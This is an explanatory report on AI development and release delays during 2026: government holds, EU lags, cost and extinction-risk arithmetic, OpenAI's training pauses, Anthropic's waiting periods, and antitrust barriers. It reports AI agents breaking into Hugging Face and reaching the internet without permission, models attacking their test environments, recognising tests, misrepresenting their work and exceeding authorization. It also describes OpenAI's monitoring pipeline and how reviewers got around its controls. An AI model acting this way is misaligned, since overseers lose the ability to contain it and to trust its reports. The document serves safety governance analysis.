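The two delays partly offset each other:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 released to the public | Government sees previews |
| June 12 | Anthropic turns off both models | – |
| June 26 | Some US organizations regain Mythos 5 | Limited preview begins on the planned launch date |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the export controls | – |
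| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | – |
| July 9 | – | Public release |

Without the government's request, OpenAI would have released GPT-5.6 to the public five days before Fable 5 returned, and customers looking for a replacement could have switched to it. Instead, GPT-5.6 came out eight days after Fable 5's return. The restriction on OpenAI therefore reduced the damage that the first order had done to Anthropic. Nothing suggests that the government intended this, but its two separate security decisions also affected competition between the two largest independent AI developers.

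If every developer has to wait equally long, their relative positions stay the same. Each model comes out later, but so does the model that replaces it. The developers lose some revenue once, when the rule begins and their schedules move back. After that, each lead lasts as long as it would have without the rule. If only one company has to wait, the delay shortens its lead with every new model.

Making all developers wait equally is hard. The rule would have to cover every serious competitor, including foreign companies and developers that let anyone download their models, because any it left out would gain on the rest. Companies with less cash would also find it harder to wait. Even an equal rule would widen the gap between the models developers use internally and those available to the public.

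A fixed, published delay that was the same for every company would leave less room for favoritism than what happened in June. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model and let a competitor's through, perhaps one in which his family had invested. The threshold for covered models would have to be public too, or officials could still choose whom to delay.

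A bill in Congress comes closer to this. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on November 10. Developers would have to give covered models to the NSA before first release, and again before deploying substantially changed versions. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by up to 30 more, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

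The deadline would protect developers from an open-ended wait like Anthropic's in June. But because reviews could be extended, the delay would not be the same for every company. If one company's review took 60 days and its rival's took 30, a 49-day lead would shrink to 19 days. The requirement to review substantial changes could also be a greater burden on companies that improve their models often, unless the rules defined "substantial" narrowly.

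## What users lose when a release comes late: the EU and the UK

European users were already waiting for some American models years before the US government began to influence release dates. A study of four companies shows fairly clearly how often this happened, but it is harder to establish what users lost by waiting. A delay may keep them from using a slightly better product or something that has no substitute.

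### How often Europeans waited

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* in June 2026. It collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the US, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

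| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all releases that came late or never | 11% | 7% |
| Share of Meta's releases that came late or never | About 26% | About 15% |
| Wait for a model while it led the Epoch Capabilities Index | 71 days for Claude 3 Opus, in the web app only | None |

Of 375 releases, 11% is about 41 and 7% is about 26. The total is close to the 68 cases whose causes GovAI assessed, so a model that was late in both places probably counts twice. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine others had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready.

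The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially its limits on training models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced more difficulty than text models. The UK's law is similar to the EU's, but GovAI thinks EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to language models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act delayed anything, but the act's rules for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026, after the period the data cover.

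Delays became rarer. From January to May 2026, every model that the four companies released to the public reached the EU and the UK on time. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than European regulation, and cites the export controls that took Fable 5 off the market.

These figures measure lateness but not any resulting harm to users. The 11% combines models that came late with models that never came, so it can't be converted into an average wait. A minor update also counts as much as a flagship model. Because the US release is the baseline, a model released late everywhere doesn't count as delayed. The causes are also uncertain, since a company that wants looser rules has an incentive to blame regulation in public. GovAI says the study has not been formally peer reviewed.

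John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should consider delayed access when they design and apply AI rules. To do that, they would need to know what users lose because of the delays.

### The cost of using an older model

EU users seem to have lost little during the 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus. Developers in the EU could use the model through its API from the first day, so only users of the web app had to wait. They could still use GPT-4, which scored almost the same on the Epoch index. Some people may have preferred Claude for a particular task, which the index wouldn't reflect.

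While waiting for a new model, a user generally loses whatever advantage it has over the best available alternative. Economic forecasts can give a rough upper limit on this loss for a whole country. Conversable Economist's *How much will AI increase productivity* (2025) cites an estimate by a group of OECD economists that AI could add 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over the next decade. If a six-month delay moved the entire gain back by six months, output would be 0.15% to 0.35% lower than without the delay in each later year of the decade. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, that is $45 billion to $105 billion a year.

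Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* cites several higher forecasts, which put the gain at roughly 1.5 points a year. A gain that large would raise the loss to 0.75% of output. In Anthropic's own most extreme scenario, AI makes GDP 32% higher by 2030.

The loss from a release delay would be much smaller than these figures, because businesses could continue to adopt the models they already have. Adoption is slow. According to one forecast in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025), past productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted the technology. A six-month wait for a better model would make little difference over 20 years, unless it is the model that persuades businesses to start adopting AI.

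National statistics can't show what users lose when a single release comes late, because even the effect of all AI together is hard to find in them. US productivity growth has risen from about 1.5% to 2.2% a year, but Syverson (2026) is unsure how much of the increase comes from AI.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Nobody seems to have measured what companies or researchers lose when an improved model reaches them late. The closest evidence comes from Italy, whose data protection authority banned ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, and allowed it again on April 28.

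In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared Italian companies by their exposure to the technology. During the ban, shares in more exposed companies did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed ones. Small and newly established companies suffered most.

A 9% loss in value is too large to reflect just four weeks of lost work. If a company is worth 15 times its annual earnings, four weeks of profit make up about 0.5% of its value. Investors may have feared that the ban would last much longer or that stricter rules would follow. The result is therefore better evidence of the cost of uncertainty about access than of the cost of a short delay with a known end date.

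Studies of programmers found smaller and less consistent effects. Kreitmeir and Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian users' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the block and then recovered. Many Italians quickly found ways around the block, so some of the recovery may reflect continued use of ChatGPT. A later study of 36,000 users, *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI*, found that less experienced Italians produced more and better code in the short term. One possible reason is that they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which they were less able to spot.

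All of this concerns the sudden loss of an early chatbot that people had already built into their work. Someone who waits for a new model keeps the old one and has nothing to rearrange, so a delay should disrupt their work less. The long-term loss could still be larger if the new model can do something the old one can't.

### When a delay postpones a cure

When a release is late, users can often use an older model instead, but patients have no substitute for a treatment that hasn't been developed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues for slowing AI down, though he also writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

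The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops the argument for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart condition, where a patient who waits for a better surgeon may die first.

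His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. If aging stopped and everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer expected life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would drop to 33%.

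Bostrom then allows the launch to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *p* be the risk of killing everyone at the start and *r* the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rate is *m₀* = 1/40 before the launch and *m₁* = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The best wait, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait. The formula gives these results:

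| Initial risk of killing everyone | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Even this case for speed therefore supports a delay of several months or more under many assumptions. In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research advances fastest once people can study the finished system. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. By that reasoning, a pause in 2023 would have come too early. He adds that a premature pause could seem pointless afterwards and make people less willing to accept a later one that would help.

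Delaying an ordinary release is a much smaller decision than delaying superintelligence, and it need not delay later advances by the same amount of time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect. If useful capabilities respond similarly, such a delay would hardly postpone a cure. New medicines also need years of clinical trials, whichever AI model helped find them.

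### A break-even example

A simpler calculation shows what a delay would have to achieve to save as many lives as it costs. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, and a six-month delay postpones this benefit by exactly six months. The delay then costs 5 million lives. It breaks even if it lowers the risk of killing everyone alive by

5 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06 percentage points

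A fall in the risk from 5% to 4.94% would be enough. The example is only illustrative, and the result changes in proportion to the number of deaths AI could prevent:

| Deaths prevented per year | Cost of six months' delay | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.5 million lives | 0.006 points |
| 10 million | 5 million lives | 0.06 points |
| 62 million (all deaths at the current rate) | 31 million lives | 0.37 points |

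Under Bostrom's formula, a six-month delay would have to lower the risk by much more, about one percentage point if the initial risk is between 5% and 20%. This is partly because he assumes success would prevent nearly all deaths, and partly because he uses a constant death rate of one in 40 a year. That rate would mean about 200 million deaths a year in today's population, while the actual number is about 62 million. The actual rate seems more appropriate for a delay of a few months, and using it reduces the requirement to about 0.3 percentage points.

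The example counts every death equally, whether the person would have lived one more year or 1,000. It leaves out illness, poverty and other suffering that AI might relieve, and other threats to humanity that AI might reduce. Including these would strengthen the case for speed. Counting everyone who would be born later if humanity survived would strengthen the case for caution, but the example leaves them out too, as does Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. When he posted the paper on an online forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and stressed that a full judgment would have to include other important factors.

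People alive today can also reject the gamble for their own sake. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances.

The biggest gap in the example is that it doesn't show whether a delay lowers the risk at all. Nobody can measure a change of 0.06 points in the risk of extinction. Six months of useful safety work might lower the risk by far more than that, but the risk might rise if a less careful rival takes the lead in that time. The calculation makes the required reduction look easy to achieve, but a delay that doesn't improve safety wouldn't achieve it.

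### Years of gains from existing models

The case against delay also depends on the assumption that AI's benefits require new frontier models. A Semafor columnist disagrees, arguing that current capabilities would drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, and that realizing those gains would mainly take more data centers. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led the work on *AI 2027*, makes a similar claim in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks that over 20 years, AI frozen at today's level would still transform society about as much as the internet did.

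Both are informal judgments, but slow adoption makes them plausible. In software security, Mythos found flaws far faster than maintainers could repair them, so a better model would have added to the backlog. Many businesses likewise have more possible uses for current models than they have had time to set up.

The argument is much weaker for a permanent stop. RAND, a research organization, estimated that AI able to replace people entirely would add an average of 3.8 percentage points a year more to GDP growth than AI that only assists them. This is an upper bound that assumes the autonomous systems are safe and work as intended. Half a year of that extra growth is about 1.9% of output, but the loss from never building such systems would grow every year.

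Existing models also can't replace future ones in every field. They may speed up laboratory work and the search for new drugs during a delay, but if a cure depends on an ability that no current model has, building more data centers won't bring it sooner.

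## OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI responded with a series of pauses in training and internal use. By the end of September it had also restricted one release and canceled another. OpenAI made these decisions itself, whereas the government had requested the staged release of GPT-5.6 in June.

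OpenAI had already paused the use of one model that year. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on July 20, describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

### What stopped in August

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI used the pause to secure its research environments, attack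 them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring.

The pause was narrow. OpenAI did not announce a stop to pretraining, and according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), other research and work on customer products continued. After the two weeks, OpenAI resumed smaller training runs under stricter controls. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of its next flagship model, Astra, on hold. OpenAI first wanted to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment on smaller runs. It restarted the large run on August 28, after introducing new safety and security requirements. On September 1, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

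On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, so it also paused any Astra work that did not meet a stricter security standard, although Astra had played no part in the breach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it would delay the release. By August 18, some Astra work met the new standard, but much was still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research.

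### What the new safeguards cost

OpenAI now isolates programs that run code written by a model, so that one compromised program can't reach the internet or other internal networks by itself. It also monitors far more of its own work. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

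OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference (running a model to produce output) adds roughly 20% to the computing power that inference uses. On a fixed number of chips, ten weeks of fully monitored inference would then take 12 weeks. That two-week delay equals the one caused by the August pause, and it would recur with every ten weeks of such work for as long as the monitoring continues. The 20% figure varies between workloads, and the overall slowdown is probably smaller because training also includes computation that isn't inference.

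OpenAI did not say how much the pause cost, though it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research." Experts told Fortune that investigating the breach had probably used $4 million to $15 million in computing power. Idle chips could have cost more. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics chips to train Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If that many chips had stood idle for two weeks, OpenAI would have lost about 34 million chip-hours, worth about $67 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. But it could have used many of those chips for the work that continued.

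### The restricted release of Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning about its cyber abilities. The company had not published a release date before the delay, so outsiders can't calculate how late the model was. By the release, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level. It first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities and planned to include more defenders later.

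OpenAI reports clear improvements in the safeguards. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, modeled on the July breach, gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This result is less reassuring because Astra recognizes around half of its tests as tests. OpenAI also warned that the extra checks could interrupt users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

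### The wider pause in September

On September 20, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in another training run reached the public internet without permission. In its safety case, the argument that the run was safe enough to conduct, OpenAI had assumed that this could not happen. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, it said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further. It would not resume training the model involved.

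The pause ended on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives OpenAI's count of 11 days, which starts on September 20. But AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report, dates the decision to halt development to September 25. Counted from that date, the wider pause lasted six days. OpenAI did not disclose the restart until October 23.

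During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which OpenAI fixed. It also barred internet access before restarting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use, so the exercise helped them too.

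OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met its conditions. It concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a more difficult one. In a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found ways around OpenAI's internal controls. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

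### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing difficult tasks, but it was more likely to misrepresent what it had done and to go beyond what the user had authorized. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the fault is hard to correct because an agent trained to push through obstacles, as users want, may also push past its limits.

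OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further for later versions of GPT-6. GPT-6.1 would have come out in October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 17 to 47 days later, on November 17. If GPT-6.2 served the customers GPT-6.1 was meant for, they waited a few weeks for a better-behaved model.

### Dates and conditions

None of these delays had an end date that OpenAI published in advance:

| What stopped | How long | What ended it |
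|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | OpenAI named no test, but secured its systems during the pause |
| The largest reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| Astra work below the new security standard, from August 7 | Varied | Each workload had to meet the standard |
| Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models | Six to 11 days, until October 1 | Repairs and further security tests |
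| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Nothing, as OpenAI chose to develop later versions |

The first pause looks most like a fixed delay, but OpenAI announced its length afterwards and did not say whether it had chosen two weeks beforehand. The other training pauses ended when OpenAI decided it had met a condition, so it could resume smaller runs before the largest one and, in September, restart as soon as it was satisfied with the repairs. A two-week rule would have extended the September pause by at least three days. But the conditions were only as reliable as OpenAI's tests, and the requirements it met in August did not prevent the September incident.

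### Pausing while rivals continue

OpenAI's August announcement came days after Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough and that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public.

Companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in early September, at about the same time as GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, according to *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* (Asianet Newsable). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026).

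The effect of a pause by one company depends on the danger. In July and September, the danger was that OpenAI's own agents might break out of its systems, and stopping a company's agents lowers that risk whatever other developers do. One company's pause does little if the danger is that the whole field is moving too fast, because other developers carry on.

A company that pauses may also fall behind its competitors. At worst, OpenAI's two-week pause would have delayed its next release by two weeks and shortened its lead by as much, but the company probably lost less time because so much of its work continued. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but weakened that commitment in February 2026.

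Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI did not rule out releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

The case for the clause is that holding back a model protects the public less when an equally dangerous one is already available. But a second dangerous model can add to the harm, and if other companies adopted the same clause, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September posts about Astra. It is now rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the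 clause may change.

### Why companies can't simply agree to wait

An equal wait would leave the leading companies' relative positions unchanged, but agreeing on one is risky under US antitrust law because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. OpenAI needed no agreement to pause on its own.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason," weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. A shared delay could count as limiting output, since competitors would be agreeing on when to release products. Customers would get new models later and could not turn to a rival that had not delayed.

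A well-designed pause may be especially vulnerable under antitrust law. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. These details make it harder for a company to cheat, but they also make the pause look more like a cartel agreement. Another Lawfare article calls coordinated pausing a hard case, so the outcome in court is uncertain.

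Amodei called for slower AI development on September 12, and other AI executives supported him. Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

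Existing protections cover only part of what the companies might want to do:

- **Joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act ensures that courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, and it can limit damages. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* considers this only partial protection. An agreement to postpone training or a release is also not obviously joint research.
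- **Small market shares.** Federal guidelines from 2000 protected collaborations with no more than 20% of a market. The International Center for Law & Economics wants the agencies to restore this protection, but it never covered agreements that were illegal per se. The leading AI companies together would also probably exceed 20%.
- **Security information.** A 2014 policy statement says that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. It does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or release dates, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out.

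### Exemptions, guidance and rules

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, used the term "moat-digging". He suspects that large companies want regulation and an exemption to protect themselves from competitors. Amodei proposed a narrow waiver, but PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

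Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that genuine collaboration on safety is already legal. That should reassure companies that want to share test methods or warn each other about flaws, but it does not settle whether they may agree to hold back their models for six weeks.

A company could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before carrying it out, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But guidance only describes what the government intends to do, and it would not stop consumers from suing.

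*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests an alternative to an agreement between companies. A professional body for AI developers, comparable to the American Medical Association, could forbid its members to build unsafe AI. Courts might judge such a standard under the rule of reason if it corrected a market failure and did not directly affect prices or output. The paper claims only that this legal position is arguable. A ban on unsafe work would fit those conditions better than a fixed delay, which directly limits when companies can supply a product.

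Congress could grant an exemption for a defined kind of pause, which would protect companies more than guidance would. It could also impose the delay by law, so that companies would not need an agreement with their competitors.

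## Anthropic's six-week delay and the proposed waiting periods

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model and would wait 14 days before using new frontier models for some kinds of research. He also asked Congress to impose a longer wait on every frontier developer. Such a waiting period keeps a model from helping to build its successor, which a release delay does not do.

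### Three measures and a proposal

Many headlines reported a single pause, but Anthropic's measures stop different kinds of work and end in different ways:

| Measure | What stops | How long | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research, use of existing models |
| Hold on general release | Public release of new frontier models | Until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse | Work inside the company |
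| 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to make future models more capable | 14 days after training | Safety and security work, research with older models |
| Proposed legal wait | The same use, at every frontier developer | 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend | Research with older models |

Amodei said no safety incident prompted the pretraining delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

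The hold on general release has no end date. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 to the public three weeks earlier, so the hold affects newer models. Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times. A hold on public release alone would be the kind of delay that AI Futures Notes warned about, because a model can keep helping with AI research while the public waits.

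The 14-day wait covers each model that advances the frontier. Alignment and security work can start as soon as Anthropic approves a model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. In February, Anthropic allowed 24 hours for its review of Mythos Preview, but that review delayed all wide internal use.

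The 14-day wait is the only fixed delay among Anthropic's own measures. The pretraining delay has a minimum length, but Anthropic decides when it ends by judging its own progress.

### What Anthropic did with the six weeks

Amodei wanted the time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic moved dozens of people from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to security, alignment and monitoring, and was in the process of moving well over 100, Business Today reports. It set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, replaced some outside software with its own, and reviewed its training data. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though an attacker could not necessarily have used all of them.

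Some of this work had begun in the summer, after incidents in which Claude models took unauthorized actions during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams and given pretraining researchers security work. Each team had to meet predefined security criteria before returning to its previous work.

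Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post by a software developer, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the pretraining delay to investors. On October 26, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company wrote that it had "recently" chosen to put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month." The developer objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, but believes that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

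The company's main loss from the delay was time. Amodei wrote of "costly delays," as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports, and called six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also most of the median lead of about seven weeks. Anthropic would lose the full six weeks only if its next model came out that late and its rivals kept to their schedules. It may lose less, because its researchers can improve the plan for the training run while they wait.

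### Slowing down without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

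These reasons count against different kinds of pause. The worry about authoritarian states is a much weaker objection if those states join the pause. The loss of AI's benefits is a serious objection to stopping for decades, but a much weaker one to stopping for months. The argument against pausing therefore depends mostly on the claim that AI can be built safely. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how Anthropic would find out if it were wrong. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party took part.

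Amodei wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement rather than a stop. He worries that a model could build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

A ban on all use of AI in AI research would stop a lot of ordinary work, because AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data and to make their chips run more efficiently. A waiting period avoids having to sort such tasks into safe and dangerous ones. Researchers may automate any task, but only with models that people have had time to study.

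The speed limit is one of five principles Amodei proposes for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, evaluators who work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees, and limits on the pace of the frontier as a whole. The waiting period would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities," a phrase a law would have to define.

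### How the delays add up

Without a waiting period, a developer can put each model to work on the next one as soon as training ends. If the new model speeds up research, its successor arrives sooner and may speed up research even more. Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Every new model has to wait before it joins the research, so the developer loses time again with each generation.

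Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, worked out what Anthropic's 14 days could add up to. He assumed that once recursive self-improvement takes off, Anthropic needs six more generations of Claude before it can no longer control its AI. If all progress stops during each wait and nothing accumulates for later, the total delay is

6 × 14 = 84 days

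Häggström chose assumptions that make the wait look as useful as possible. He thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate.

Research doesn't stop during the wait, however, because the developer can still use its previous model. Suppose the older model lets research proceed at a fraction *f* of the speed it would have with the new one. Over *n* generations, a wait of *w* days then costs

delay = *n* × *w* × (1 − *f*)

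Häggström's sum is the case in which *f* is zero. The table keeps his six generations and varies the usefulness of the older model:

| Research speed with the older model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (research stops) | 84 days | 360 days | 540 days |
| 50% | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |
| 80% | 17 days | 72 days | 108 days |

The formula holds only while a generation takes longer to build than the waiting period lasts. If a developer could produce a better model every 30 days, a 60-day wait would leave its researchers using a model about two generations old, and research would fall further behind what the newest model could do. A fixed waiting period therefore restrains a fast loop more than a slow one. Faster progress makes each day of this wait more effective, whereas it is a problem for most other fixed delays because more happens before they end.

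Häggström objects that 84 days is far too little. Normally he would be grateful for three extra months of life, but he thinks Amodei has better options, including giving up the project. He had compared Amodei's first essay on pacing to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he changed the lower speed to 85. He also objects that Amodei wants everyone to wait 60 to 90 days but will adopt only a 14-day wait on his own. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

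In his arithmetic, the wait only delays the same catastrophe by 84 days. But if testers discover during the wait that a model has dangerous goals, they can keep it from shaping its successor, and the catastrophe might not happen. Two weeks may be too short for that, since two rounds of tests and a repair took 11 to 35 days in the example schedule. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release and actively worked on the evaluation for three of them, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. A 60-day wait would be long enough even if the tests and repair took the full 35 days.

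### What the AI Futures model predicts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a computer model of how AI could speed up AI research. Lifland used it to estimate how long the waiting periods would delay two milestones. The earlier is AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and the later is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

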